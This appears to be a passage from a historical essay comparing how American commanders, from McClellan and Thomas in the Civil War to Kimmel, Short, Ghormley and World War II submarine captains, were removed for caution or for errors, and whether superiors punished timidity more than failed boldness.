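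None of this fully answers Lincoln's argument. Lee's army had lost men at a higher rate at Antietam and was worse supplied, and it too was recovering while McClellan waited. Jamieson and Wineman note that nearly two months in the Shenandoah Valley allowed Lee to collect recruits, convalescents and stragglers. Lincoln's reasoning of 9 April applied again, and to justify waiting, McClellan would have had to show that he was gaining strength faster than Lee.

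His other defense, that he could not risk the only field army in the East, deserves more weight. In September he led the one Union force there that could fight Lee in the open. Two corps stayed behind to guard Washington, but many of those troops had lost at Bull Run less than three weeks earlier. If he had lost his army at Antietam, Lee could have threatened Washington or Baltimore and perhaps won recognition from Britain and France. A general in that position should treat a defeat as worse than a missed victory. This is a decent reason for keeping some reserve on 17 September, but a weaker one on 18 September, when Lee's army was smaller still and had a river behind it, and weaker again in October, when Lee was far from Maryland's cities.

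### Political motives

McClellan was a Democrat who thought the North should restore the Union without attacking slavery. On 7 July, just after retreating from Richmond, he wrote Lincoln a letter about his political views, which he admitted were not strictly part of his duties. He wanted the army to respect Southerners' property, including their slaves. Lincoln read the letter and pocketed it without replying. Radical Republicans in Congress, who wanted a harsher war, suggested that McClellan's timidity bordered on treason.

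The timing of the removal also looks political. New York and several other states voted on 4 November, and Lincoln signed the order the next day. Dismissing the most prominent Democrat in the army before the elections might have lost Republicans votes. According to Hay, Lincoln also said he had begun to fear that McClellan did not want to hurt the enemy, a suspicion about his loyalty that was more serious than a complaint about slowness.

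But Lincoln had known McClellan's views since July and still gave him back his army in September. When Lincoln did remove McClellan, he replaced him with Ambrose Burnside, a friend of McClellan's who was not a Radical and who accepted partly to keep the command from a rival. A president who mainly wanted a politically reliable general would hardly have picked Burnside. About two weeks before removing McClellan, Lincoln had removed Don Carlos Buell, who commanded in Kentucky and who, Jamieson and Wineman write, was no more aggressive than McClellan. But Buell also wanted to leave slaveholders' property alone, so his removal does not show whether Lincoln objected to his caution or his politics.

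Politics probably explains the date of the removal and some of the pressure for it, but McClellan's caution explains more of the decision. Lincoln had objected to that caution for seven months and had given McClellan specific chances to answer the objection.

### Burnside attacks at Fredericksburg

Burnside had twice refused the command, but he moved quickly once he had it. Within two days, according to the National Park Service's *Battle of Fredericksburg History*, he proposed a rapid forty-mile march to Fredericksburg, on the Rappahannock River, from which he could advance on Richmond. His leading troops reached the river opposite the town on 17 November, when about 400 Confederates were defending it.

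The plan needed pontoons, or floating bridges, which had not arrived. Joseph Hooker, one of Burnside's generals, suggested crossing at a ford upstream. Burnside remembered that a river had divided McClellan's army on the peninsula and feared that rising water would divide his own, so he waited. By the time the pontoons came on 25 November, Lee's men covered the crossings. By early December Burnside had 120,000 men, and Lee had 73,000 on the hills behind the town.

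Burnside could have stopped there for the winter, but Jamieson and Wineman judge that impatience in Washington made this politically impossible. Lincoln had just removed McClellan for waiting, and Burnside was unlikely to wait. On 13 December he attacked at two places. To the south, George Meade's division broke through the Confederate line, but the nearest supporting general declined to help because Meade was not his commander. Franklin, who commanded that wing, later ignored an order to attack with his whole force. On the other side of the field, brigade after brigade crossed open ground toward a stone wall below Marye's Heights, and none reached it. Burnside wanted to lead another charge himself the next day, but his generals talked him out of it.

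The Union lost 12,653 men and the Confederates just over 5,400. In January 1863 Lincoln gave the army to Hooker.

Replacing McClellan with Burnside did not help in the short run. Fredericksburg is a poor test of boldness, though, because the one clear opportunity came in November, when Burnside was cautious, and had passed by the time he attacked. He seems to have thought Lincoln simply wanted a battle. But Lincoln's letters had asked McClellan to fight before the enemy could dig in, and in October Lincoln had warned against attacking Lee in fortifications.

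Lincoln's treatment of other generals also suggests that he did not punish caution more than failed attacks. By early 1863 he had replaced four generals at the head of an army in Virginia, and McClellan was the only one he replaced for doing too little. Irvin McDowell and Pope, whom he replaced before McClellan, had attacked and lost at First and Second Bull Run respectively. Burnside was replaced after McClellan. Meade, who commanded at Gettysburg in July 1863, let Lee escape across the Potomac much as McClellan had. Lincoln was bitterly disappointed, but he kept Meade, who had just won the battle and had taken command only days before it. This is a very small sample, and the men differed in many ways, but it suggests that a Union general in Virginia risked his post most by losing, and that he could also be removed if he did too little for long enough.

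### Thomas at Nashville, December 1864

Two years later Ulysses Grant, by then general in chief, nearly removed George Thomas, who turned out to have good reasons for waiting. On 30 November 1864 the Confederate general John Bell Hood attacked a Union force at Franklin, Tennessee, and lost over 6,000 men. He still followed the Union force to Nashville, and from 2 December he camped outside the city with fewer than 30,000 men. Thomas, the Union commander at Nashville, had more than 50,000, but many were garrison troops or new arrivals, and much of his cavalry had no horses.

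Grant, who was hundreds of miles away in Virginia, wanted Thomas to attack immediately because he feared that Hood would slip around Nashville and march for the Ohio River. On 2 December 1864 Stanton wrote to Grant that Thomas's plan looked like "the McClellan and Rosecrans strategy of do nothing". William Rosecrans was another general the government had thought slow. On 6 December Grant ordered Thomas to attack at once and not wait for horses.

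On 8 December Thomas had still not moved, and Grant told Halleck that Thomas should hand over command to his subordinate John Schofield. Halleck answered that Grant could give the order, but that nobody in Washington seemed to want it. The next day Grant asked for the order and the War Department drew it up, but Grant suspended it after Thomas reported that freezing rain had covered the ground with ice. On 13 December Grant sent General John Logan toward Nashville to take over if Thomas had still not attacked. Grant then set out himself.

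The ice melted on 14 December, and Thomas attacked the next morning. Over two days he struck Hood's left with most of his force, including cavalry now mounted on horses seized across Tennessee and Kentucky. The cavalry rode around Hood's flank, dismounted and attacked his line from behind. Hood lost about 6,000 men, most of them prisoners, and Thomas about 3,000. Hood's army never fought again as an effective force, and he resigned its command in January. Logan had reached Louisville when he heard of Thomas's victory.

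Thomas's delay resembled McClellan's, including the trouble with horses, but it favored his own side. At Yorktown the Confederates had multiplied their numbers in two weeks. At Nashville Hood could expect few reinforcements and had sent away much of his own cavalry, so Thomas grew relatively stronger each day. Grant reasonably feared that Hood might march north, but unlike Thomas, he could not see how little Hood's exhausted army could do in the ice.

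In his report of July 1865, Grant called the victory "a vindication of that distinguished officer's judgment", but he did not concede that he had been wrong to press Thomas. Thomas might also have won a week earlier with fewer horsemen, in which case the delay achieved less than his admirers claim. He kept his command partly through luck, since Grant would probably not have suspended the order to relieve him on 9 December without the ice.

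### Warren at Five Forks, April 1865

Gouverneur Warren, a corps commander in Virginia, was less fortunate. On 31 March 1865 Grant was trying to get around the end of Lee's lines at Petersburg, south of Richmond. Confederates under George Pickett had driven back Philip Sheridan's Union cavalry, and Warren received orders to march his corps through the night to help. A swollen stream with no usable bridge held up part of the corps.

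Grant had already lost patience with Warren. In his memoirs he complained of Warren's "dilatory movements" on 31 March and wrote that he had feared Warren would fail Sheridan at the last moment. On the morning of 1 April he sent Sheridan permission to relieve Warren if Sheridan thought it best.

Sheridan had Pickett pinned at a crossroads called Five Forks and wanted Warren's infantry to hit the end of Pickett's line before dark. The attack began soon after four o'clock. Sheridan had misjudged where the line ended by about half a mile, so two of Warren's three divisions marched past it into the woods. Warren rode after them and turned them around, and they came in behind the Confederates. The Union troops took more than 2,000 prisoners. Lee abandoned Petersburg and Richmond the following night and surrendered on 9 April.

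Sheridan relieved Warren on the evening of the victory. He reported that Warren had not exerted himself to bring up his corps, and that his manner suggested he "wished the sun to go down" before the troops were ready. Because the battle was already over and the war in Virginia ended eight days later, the removal can hardly have improved anything or done much to encourage other commanders.

Warren asked for an inquiry almost at once, but Grant refused, first as head of the army and later as president. Rutherford Hayes, the next president, granted it in 1879, and a court of inquiry, which investigates but cannot punish, heard testimony from Warren and Sheridan. The court criticized Warren's handling of his corps on 31 March and held that he should have started two divisions toward Sheridan sooner that night, but it sided with him on Sheridan's charges. It found no unnecessary delay in bringing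 up the corps on 1 April and credited Warren's efforts with correcting the course of the two stray divisions.

The officers on the court had some reason to side against Warren, because Sheridan was by then one of the most senior generals in the Army and Grant was a former president. That makes their findings in Warren's favor more believable. Given those findings, Sheridan's reason for removing Warren rested largely on how Warren had seemed to him while the troops were forming up late in the day. Grant had invited Sheridan earlier that day to act on his doubts. Warren spent the rest of his career as an engineer officer and died in August 1882, three months before the government published the findings.

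## Kimmel and Short after Pearl Harbor

Admiral Husband Kimmel and Lieutenant General Walter Short lost their commands nine days after Japanese planes attacked Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Kimmel led the Pacific Fleet, and Short led the Army forces whose main job was to protect it. They had taken too few precautions against an air attack. Nobody had complained that they were too slow, as superiors had complained about McClellan and Thomas.

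The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) counted over 300 planes from six Japanese carriers in the attack. In less than two hours, the planes destroyed or badly damaged 188 American planes and eight battleships. The attack killed 2,403 Americans, and the Japanese lost 29 planes and five midget submarines.

### The war warning and the parked aircraft

On 27 November, Washington had warned both men that war was close. Admiral Harold Stark, the Navy's senior officer, told Kimmel to treat his dispatch as "a war warning". He expected a Japanese move within days and named the Philippines, Borneo and the Kra Peninsula, between Thailand and Malaya, as likely targets. He ordered Kimmel to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment", without saying what that meant.

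The War Department, writing in the name of General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, told Short that hostile action was "possible at any moment". It ordered him to carry out reconnaissance and take any other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians or revealing his intentions. It also told him that if war came, the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act.

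The Roberts Commission (1942), which investigated the attack for President Franklin Roosevelt, printed the definitions of Short's three levels of alert. Alert No. 1 was a defense against sabotage and uprisings "with no threat from without". No. 2 added defense against attack by aircraft, ships and submarines, and No. 3 put every unit in its battle position. Short chose No. 1. His men parked the planes close together so that a few guards could protect them all from saboteurs. The planes needed four hours' notice to fly. Short's mobile antiaircraft guns were not in position, and their ammunition was in storage elsewhere.

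Japanese pilots therefore found rows of aircraft parked wingtip to wingtip, and very few American fighters got into the air. Short also had mobile radar sets, which he ran from four to seven each morning, mainly for training. On 7 December a soldier who had stayed on to practice picked up a large flight about 130 miles away. He reported it at 7:20, thirty-five minutes before the attack. The inexperienced lieutenant on duty knew American planes might be in the area and took no action.

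Short had reported to Washington that he was on alert against sabotage and in touch with the Navy. Nobody there pointed out that his report did not mention reconnaissance. The next day Washington sent him a message about sabotage, and he took it as approval. The Roberts Commission, which blamed him for much else, accepted that these exchanges tended to make him think he had done enough.

### Kimmel's patrol planes

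The Navy was responsible for long-range air patrols from Hawaii, but Kimmel was not conducting them. A complete search, far enough out to find a carrier before it launched its planes, needed 84 aircraft a day on 16-hour flights. Kimmel and Short together had 49 serviceable Catalina flying boats and six suitable Army bombers, and crews could not make such long flights every day. If each Catalina flew one day in three, about 16 could search each day, covering roughly a fifth of the circle around Hawaii.

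Kimmel also wanted the Catalina flying boats to scout for the fleet when it moved against Japanese positions in the Pacific, as his war plan required. He feared daily patrols would wear the planes out before the war began, and he had few spare crews. He believed any large attack would have to come from Japanese-held islands to the southwest. His war plans officer, Captain Charles McMorris, told him there was no prospect of a surprise air attack on Hawaii. On the morning of the attack, according to the U.S. Navy's *Patrol Wing TWO Report for Pearl Harbor Attack* (1941), half the patrol planes were on four hours' notice.

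The Pentagon's 1995 review, *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, rejected this defense. Its author, Under Secretary of Defense Edwin Dorn, argued that Kimmel could have ordered a partial search and used cruisers and destroyers as lookouts. Dorn is right that a partial search was possible, but it might not have helped. Kimmel would probably have searched to the southwest, where he thought the danger lay, and the Japanese carriers came from the north.

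Kimmel held the planes back to save them for an offensive, and he accepted a risk to his base in the meantime. His reason was nearly the opposite of McClellan's reasons for holding back troops. He also acted quickly against the threat he did expect. After the war warning, he exceeded his authority by ordering his ships to attack any Japanese submarine found near Oahu, and a patrol plane and the destroyer *Ward* sank one outside the harbor more than an hour before the bombing started.

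Keeping the battleships in port was more clearly a precaution. According to the U.S. Navy's history website, Kimmel's carriers were away on missions to outlying islands, and he considered battleships without air cover highly vulnerable at sea. Ships sunk at sea would also have gone down in deep water with most of their crews. The harbor was shallow enough for the Navy to return six of the eight battleships to service.

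### Why they were removed

Frank Knox, the secretary of the Navy, flew to Hawaii the day after the attack. In his *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, he attributed the Japanese success to "a lack of a state of readiness against such an air attack" in both services, and added that Kimmel and Short had agreed with him. Roosevelt received the report on 14 December. Two days later, after consulting Roosevelt, Knox relieved Kimmel and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, relieved Short. Both officers returned to their permanent two-star ranks.

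Stimson explained that men responsible for the safety of the base should not also be the subjects of an investigation into its defense. This practical reason is consistent with the investigation Roosevelt had just ordered. Dorn thought the government also needed to restore confidence in the command of the Pacific. He noted that superiors usually remove the most senior officers in person and confirm it in a short note without reasons, so there is no fuller statement to check. Nothing in Knox's report or Stimson's explanation suggests that either commander had been timid.

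Admiral Ernest King, who succeeded Stark, later wrote that Kimmel's failings were "faults of omission rather than faults of commission". An omission can come from caution, as when a general will not attack because he fears losses, or from carelessness, as when he posts no sentries. Kimmel's and Short's omissions were closer to carelessness.

Their omissions would also have gone unnoticed if the Japanese had struck only where Stark expected. In the ten days before the attack, nobody in Washington questioned Short's alert or Kimmel's reading of "defensive deployment."

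### The inquiries from 1942 to 2000

The government investigated Pearl Harbor nine times between 1941 and 1946. The Roberts Commission, led by a Supreme Court justice, heard 127 witnesses in five weeks and reported in January 1942 that both commanders had committed a "dereliction of duty" by not consulting each other about the warnings. Short assumed the Navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed the Army was running its radar around the clock. They met four times between 27 November and 3 December, mostly to discuss garrisons for Wake and Midway, and neither asked the other whether his assumption was correct. Headlines implied a broader finding, but the commission called their failure to judge the situation correctly and prepare for an air attack "errors of judgment".

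Historians at the U.S. National Security Agency describe the commission's hearings as hostile to the two commanders. Time magazine wrote in 1942 that the verdict was harsh but measured and that the country was not hunting for a scapegoat. Dereliction was not then a court-martial offense under that name, and Dorn thought the commission had deliberately avoided the names of actual offenses, such as "neglect of duty".

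Short applied to retire, hoping the Army would refuse, and the Army accepted. Kimmel took Short's application as a hint and applied too. A 2003 staff college paper, *Held to a Higher Standard*, states that the Navy forced Kimmel into retirement, but Dorn found no evidence that anyone had ordered either man to retire. Kimmel asked for a court-martial to clear his name and never got one. A trial would probably have revealed that American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages.

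In 1944 Congress ordered the Army and Navy to investigate again. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that nobody in the naval service had committed an offense or incurred serious blame. King overruled it because he thought Kimmel and Stark had both lacked the "superior judgment" their posts required, and James Forrestal, by then secretary of the Navy, agreed. The Army's board criticized Short, but also Marshall and Secretary of State Cordell Hull. The Army's chief lawyer considered Short's errors honest mistakes, not criminal neglect.

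The joint committee of Congress had the decoded Japanese messages, which the Roberts Commission had not discussed in its report. In July 1946 the committee's majority found that the Hawaiian commanders had failed to act on the warnings, to coordinate their defenses and to scout as well as their equipment allowed. It called these failures "errors of judgment and not derelictions of duty". The minority put more blame on Washington, but still criticized the commanders for concluding that Hawaii was safe.

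After the war Congress let officers retire at the highest rank they had held. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Pearl Harbor* (2021) describes Kimmel and Short as apparently the only two officers of the war who did not retire at that rank. In 1991 most members of an Army review board voted to raise Short's rank, but a senior Army official rejected their recommendation. Senator Strom Thurmond then pressed the Pentagon to reopen both cases. Dorn reported in December 1995 that responsibility should be "broadly shared", but that he had no good reason to raise either man's rank. He argued that retirement with three or four stars was a privilege for satisfactory service at that level, and that their superiors had judged their service unsatisfactory.

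A HistoryNet review, *Kimmel, Short, and Pearl Harbor*, calls Dorn's report "a political animal from the beginning". But the political pressure came mainly from the families' supporters, and Dorn decided against them, so his conclusion is hard to explain as a concession to that pressure.

In May 1999 the Senate voted in favor of advancing Kimmel and Short. According to the Congressional Record (1999), the senators declared that leaving out only these two men served to "perpetuate the myth that the senior commanders in Hawaii were derelict". In October 2000 Congress asked the president, in a defense authorization act, to advance them. Only the president can nominate them, and Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all left office without doing so.

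### What Washington knew and did not send

The strongest defense of Kimmel and Short is that Washington kept intelligence from them. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages under the code name Magic. The table follows Dorn's comparison of what each party knew before the attack.

| Date, 1941 | Information | Washington | Kimmel | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Tokyo wants the exact position of each ship in Pearl Harbor | Yes | No | No |
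| 27 November | War warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 December | Japan's navy has changed its radio call signs early | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 December | Nobody can locate four Japanese carriers | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 to 6 December | Japanese diplomats are burning their codes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 December | Japan's final reply to the United States is on its way | Yes | No | No |
| 7 December | Japan's envoys must deliver that reply at 1 p.m. | Yes | No | No |

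Only the first message pointed to Hawaii. If Kimmel had seen it, he might have asked why Tokyo needed to know which berth each battleship occupied. Dorn thought it might equally have increased fears of sabotage, which would have confirmed Short's choice of alert. The two messages of the last day and a half showed that war was about to begin, but not where. The deadline, 1 p.m. in Washington, was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Marshall sent a final warning about it, which arrived after the attack.

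The Roberts Commission thought this warning would have been too late to be of much use even if it had arrived at seven, as intended. That seems right for the Army, whose planes needed four hours to get ready and most of whose antiaircraft batteries needed more than two. But it seems too strong for the fleet, because an hour would have given crews time to man their guns and close watertight doors.

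Washington had also unintentionally reassured Kimmel and Short with warnings that focused on the Far East. Marshall's and Stark's staffs did not expect an attack on Hawaii either. Kimmel and Short had both asked repeatedly for more planes.

Dorn countered by listing what Kimmel and Short did know. In early 1941 both received a letter in which Knox ranked air bombing first among the dangers to the fleet. In March their own air commanders warned that a fast raiding force could arrive without any warning from intelligence. A British carrier had crippled Italian battleships in harbor at Taranto the year before. Kimmel's own standing orders assumed that Japan might open a war with a surprise attack on ships in Pearl Harbor. When he learned that American intelligence had lost track of four carriers, he assumed they were in home waters and did not tell Short. Kimmel complained that officials in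 Washington withheld information a commander needed, and the same complaint applies to him here.

Dorn was right to conclude that Kimmel and Short made errors of judgment. The precautions they neglected against an air attack would have taken little effort. Short could have spread out his aircraft and run his radar all day with the men he had. If the two commanders had talked, each would have learned that the other was not keeping watch. Dorn thought these steps could have made the disaster smaller but not prevented it.

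### MacArthur in the Philippines

Douglas MacArthur, who commanded American forces in the Philippines, also lost much of his air force on the ground that day, despite having far more warning. He learned of the Pearl Harbor attack at about 3:30 a.m. local time. Early that morning his air commander, Lewis Brereton, asked to bomb Japanese airfields on Formosa, now Taiwan, but MacArthur's chief of staff told him to wait. Japanese bombers reached Clark Field, the main American air base, soon after noon. They destroyed about half of MacArthur's 35 heavy bombers and more than fifty modern fighters. MacArthur later denied having heard of Brereton's proposal.

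Of the three commanders, only MacArthur had a headquarters that held back forces ready to attack, which is much closer to excessive caution than anything Kimmel or Short did. Roosevelt kept him in command, promoted him to full general that month and awarded him the Medal of Honor in 1942. No inquiry followed, and the section on the Philippine attack in the joint committee's 1946 report is less than a page long.

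MacArthur had some advantages unrelated to his performance. The raid on Clark killed about 80 people, compared with 2,403 killed in Hawaii. Japanese troops began landing within days, so replacing him would have meant changing commanders during an invasion. Newspapers soon made him a hero for resisting the Japanese. Investigators also could not easily reach him.

Dorn answered such comparisons by arguing that what happened to other officers was irrelevant. That is fair on whether Kimmel deserved his removal, but it does not help explain why one commander lost his post and another kept his. The comparison suggests that the size of the defeat and the convenience of a replacement mattered more than the type of mistake.

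### Pye and the recall from Wake Island

Removing Kimmel had an immediate drawback. He had just sent a force to relieve Wake Island, an American outpost about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, where some 500 servicemen and over 1,100 civilian workers were under attack. On 11 December the defenders had beaten off a landing and sunk two Japanese destroyers. Rear Admiral Frank Jack Fletcher was on his way with the carrier *Saratoga*, fighter planes and Marine reinforcements. Chester Nimitz, Roosevelt's choice to take over the fleet, could not arrive until the end of the month, so Vice Admiral William Pye ran the operation in the meantime.

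The Japanese came back before dawn on 23 December, Wake time, with support from two of the carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. Fletcher was still more than 400 miles away. Pye called him back, and the island surrendered the same day. Pye reasoned that once the Japanese were ashore, preserving the fleet mattered more than the island. Stark had already told him that Wake had become a liability.

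Many officers aboard *Saratoga* were furious, and some of Pye's contemporaries thought him far too cautious. They had a case, since two other American carriers were at sea, the Japanese did not know that Fletcher was coming, and a surprise attack on ships busy with a landing might have done real damage. But Pye did not know how many ships he faced, and he had only three carriers to defend the whole eastern Pacific. If recalling Fletcher was a mistake, it sacrificed a garrison that would probably have fallen anyway. Going ahead could have lost him a third of his carriers, two weeks after the battleships had gone. He also expected to hand over the fleet within days, which gave him good reason not to gamble with his successor's ships.

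Kimmel had planned to fight for the island, but it is unknowable whether he would have pressed on. The Navy did not relieve Pye for cause. His temporary command ended as planned when Nimitz arrived, and he led the fleet's battleships until the autumn of 1942, when he went ashore as president of the Naval War College. That post is a respected one and came ten months after Wake, though some officers may have seen it as a judgment on what happened there. If the Navy punished caution in December 1941, it did so very mildly.

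### Ghormley and Halsey

Nimitz did remove a commander for caution ten months later. Vice Admiral Robert Ghormley led American forces in the South Pacific, where Marines landed on Guadalcanal on 7 August 1942 and captured an airfield. Two nights later a Japanese squadron sank four Allied cruisers off the island. For the next two months the Japanese brought in troops by night, while American planes controlled the sea by day.

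Ghormley had advised against landing so early. He worked long hours aboard his headquarters ship at Nouméa, in New Caledonia, and never visited Guadalcanal. Nimitz visited both places at the end of September and found the mood much gloomier at Nouméa than among the Marines fighting on Guadalcanal. In mid-October two Japanese battleships shelled the airfield and disabled about half its planes. Ghormley told Nimitz that his forces were totally inadequate to meet the attack he expected. Nimitz consulted his staff, got King's approval and replaced Ghormley with Vice Admiral William Halsey, who took over on 18 October.

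Nimitz officially told Ghormley that Halsey's talents and experience suited the situation, and thanked Ghormley for his loyal efforts. He wrote more bluntly to his own wife that Ghormley was too absorbed in detail and had not been bold enough at the right times. Nimitz wrote this in the middle of the campaign, so Ghormley's caution was probably a real reason for his removal.

Ghormley was removed for other reasons too. He was exhausted and in pain from infected teeth, and the Navy's August losses had happened under his command. He was right that he was short of ships, planes and supplies, partly because the Allies were preparing to invade North Africa. But it counted against him that he did not seem to know how to use what he had, and that his pessimism was reaching the officers under him.

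Halsey promised the Marine commander everything he had and then committed his ships freely. Eight days after taking over, he fought a carrier battle near the Santa Cruz Islands and lost the *Hornet*, leaving him with one damaged carrier. In mid-November he sent cruisers and then two battleships into the narrow waters off Guadalcanal at night, and they helped stop the largest Japanese attempt to reinforce the island. Japan withdrew its last troops in February 1943.

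Ghormley's removal probably helped. Morale improved almost at once, and Ghormley seems unlikely to have risked the battleships as Halsey did. But Halsey also had more resources. An Army regiment had landed on Guadalcanal five days before he took over, and on 24 October Roosevelt ordered his military chiefs to send every weapon they could. Ghormley later held other commands, including the naval base in Hawaii, but none in battle. The Navy also replaced some of its submarine captains that year, and passivity was one of the complaints against them.

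Halsey's later career gives some support to the strong form of the claim. In October 1944, at Leyte Gulf in the Philippines, he took his carriers and battleships north after a Japanese decoy and left a strait unguarded. Only a small force of escort carriers and destroyers stood between the Japanese battleships and the landing area. In December he kept his fleet in the path of a typhoon, which sank three destroyers and killed nearly 800 men. A court of inquiry held him chiefly responsible for the losses but attributed them to errors of judgment made under the stress of war, nearly the same words the joint committee of Congress would later use about Kimmel and Short.

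Halsey kept his command and received a fifth star. By then he had two years of victories behind him, whereas Kimmel had commanded for ten months and the public knew him mainly for Pearl Harbor. The typhoon also killed about a third as many men as the attack and did not cripple the Pacific Fleet at the start of a war. An officer in 1945 could reasonably have concluded from Halsey's career that the Navy forgave boldness. But he could also have concluded from Kimmel's removal that after a large enough disaster, it hardly mattered whether a commander had been timid, rash or watching for the wrong threat.

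## American submarine captains in 1942

The American submarine force offers more cases to compare than the admirals at Pearl Harbor and Guadalcanal do. About 130 officers commanded submarines in the first year of the war with Japan, and the Navy relieved between 29 and 40 of them. A captain on patrol operated alone, thousands of miles from his superiors, as captains had in Byng's day. His superiors judged him mainly by the patrol report he wrote and the ships he claimed to have sunk.

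### Caution in peacetime training

Before the war the Navy trained its submarines to attack enemy warships in support of its own battle fleet. The United States had signed treaties against sinking merchant ships without warning, so captains practiced on fast warships with escorts, which are the hardest targets. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy ordered them to sink all Japanese shipping.

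Clay Blair, who served in a submarine during the war and later interviewed hundreds of veterans, wrote in *Silent Victory* (1975) that captains "caught" by the other side in exercises were reprimanded, while older officers who went by the book rose to command. The exercises convinced captains that aircraft, sonar (detection by underwater sound) and depth charges could very easily destroy a submarine. They thought it fatal to surface within 500 miles of an enemy airbase. According to The Diplomat's *How Pearl Harbor Shaped US Submarine Doctrine* (2013), the Navy trained them to dive as soon as they sighted the enemy.

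The captains preferred to attack from deep water, aiming by sound alone, because a raised periscope might give the submarine away. Benere (1992), in *A Critical Examination of the U.S. Navy's Use of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, cites a postwar analysis of 4,873 American submarine attacks. Captains made only 31 of them by sound, and all 31 failed.

Rear Admiral Thomas Withers, who took over the Pacific Fleet's submarines in January 1941, tried to make training more realistic. He recounted in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that he suspended the peacetime rules for target practice and sent submarines on trial patrols. But he thought his crews took aircraft too lightly, so he had planes drop bombs the size of firecrackers on submerged submarines. Some crews found the bombs on deck when they surfaced. A retired submariner, writing for the Naval Submarine League, judged that captains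 early in the war feared aircraft far more than they needed to.

Once the war began, Withers saw each captain before he left on patrol. He "preached aggressiveness but warned against rashness", and told captains not to hesitate to come home if their ship suffered any damage. He wanted to avoid heavy losses at the start, which was sensible because the Navy had only 51 submarines in the Pacific. A captain who lost his command for timidity in 1942 could therefore reasonably reply that he had done what his admiral told him.

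Captain Mike Sellers, another veteran quoted in the Naval Submarine League essay, recalled that peacetime captains rarely took chances because the consequences of failure were too severe. He thought a good wartime captain got used to acting on a 60 percent chance of success. The submarine force is one of the clearest examples of peacetime promotion favoring careful officers.

### Two counts of the removals

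Blair wrote that in 1942 the Navy relieved "about 40 skippers out of 135" for poor health, battle fatigue or failure to produce results, mostly the last. Many later writers have repeated that a third of the captains lost their commands for lack of aggression. Junge, in *The First Skipper Problem*, checked the claim against patrol records and the captains' later assignments. He found 29 reliefs among 131 captains:

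- 14 for poor patrols
- 10 over physical or mental health, some at the captain's own request
- 3 reportedly for bad planning or bad luck
- 2 for reasons nobody recorded

By this count, the Navy removed about one captain in nine for poor results, while Blair's wording implies more than one in seven. Blair named only 29 of his 40, so he may have known of others whom Junge could not trace. But Junge's figure is better to use because readers can check the names.

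Lieutenant Commander Joseph Callaghan of *Porpoise* wrote in his own report that exhaustion had made him miss a shot on his first war patrol. He told Blair he had everything a wartime captain needed except stamina. A superior could have attributed his removal to either his health or a poor patrol.

Lieutenant Commander Morton Mumma of *Sailfish* is harder to classify. On 13 December 1941 he attacked two destroyers, which dropped almost two dozen depth charges around him. Blair wrote that Mumma "went to pieces" and handed the submarine over to his executive officer, the second in command. The Navy relieved him and also gave him the Navy Cross, its second-highest award for valor. Blair guessed that the medal was meant to spare everyone embarrassment.

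Junge doubts this, and points out that four of the 14 captains relieved for poor patrols received Navy Crosses for those same patrols. Withers's account makes the medals weaker evidence that they had fought hard. The Navy Cross was then the only medal he could offer, and he admitted that, to raise morale, he recommended it for some performances that would not have earned it later. Mumma served in a separate command in the Philippines, which may have used medals in the same way.

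Removal was less final than Blair suggested. Five of the 14 captains the Navy relieved for poor patrols later commanded submarines again, and Mumma went on to lead the Navy's torpedo boats in the Southwest Pacific. Junge counts 60 reliefs among more than 700 submarine captains over the whole war, and 25 of the 60 commanded another vessel.

When a removed captain got a second command, it did not always show that his removal had been a mistake. The Navy removed Donald McGregor from command of *Gar* in November 1942 after two patrols without an attack, and soon gave him the new submarine *Seahorse*. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on *Seahorse*, he refused to attack ships whose escorts might have sonar. When his executive officer, Slade Cutter, kept urging him to attack, McGregor called Cutter crazy in front of the crew and confined him to his cabin. The Navy relieved McGregor after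 one patrol and gave *Seahorse* to Cutter. McGregor later commanded a transport ship and retired as a rear admiral.

These figures clearly support the weak form of the claim about caution. Before the war a captain could be reprimanded if his boldness got him caught, and in 1942 he could lose his submarine for not attacking. The strong form, that superiors punish caution more than errors of commission, has less support. In the first thirteen months American submarines made almost 200 patrols, and 76 of them ended without an attack, but only 14 captains lost their posts for poor patrols.

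Junge also mentions five captains who ran submarines aground. Two damaged their boats so badly that the crews had to abandon them. The Navy gave both men another submarine, although some officers recommended a court-martial for one of them. A third captain kept his command. The Navy removed the other two but gave one of them a new submarine within weeks. Five cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the submarine force was short of experienced captains and forgave most failures of either kind.

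### Kennedy and Morton in *Wahoo*

The best-known replacement was on *Wahoo* around the end of 1942. The Navy relieved Marvin Kennedy, who had commanded the submarine on its first two patrols, for not being aggressive enough. It also gave him a Silver Star for the patrol that led to his removal.

His successor, Dudley "Mush" Morton, had also lost a command a few months earlier. Captain John Haines had removed him from the old submarine *Dolphin*, calling the boat filthy and Morton incompetent to fix it. Morton reportedly told his executive officer that *Dolphin* was "a death trap" and that he was trying to get off. He was on his way out of the submarine force when Captain John Brown, who knew him from Naval Academy football, chose him for *Wahoo*. According to *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt 2009), the only reasons Brown could give were Morton's football and "the way Morton shakes hands".

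In January 1943 Morton took *Wahoo* into a Japanese-held harbor at Wewak, New Guinea, using an enlarged almanac map as a chart, and torpedoed a destroyer at close range in shallow water. Later in the patrol he attacked one convoy until he ran out of torpedoes, then went after another with his small deck gun, and *Wahoo* barely escaped the second convoy's escort. He broke with custom by having his executive officer, Richard O'Kane, work the periscope during submerged attacks. Morton sank 19 ships in ten months before *Wahoo* went down with everyone aboard in October 1943.

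Morton's success is good evidence that changing the captain could improve results. He had Kennedy's submarine and the same unreliable torpedoes, and did far better at once. But Kennedy had only two patrols, and writers remember this pair because the change worked so well. On *Snapper*, the Navy relieved Hamilton Stone and then relieved his successor after two patrols. On one patrol, Morton himself made six attacks and sank nothing. Kennedy later commanded a destroyer and won a second Silver Star, so he was probably not timid in general, though he may well have been too cautious for submarines.

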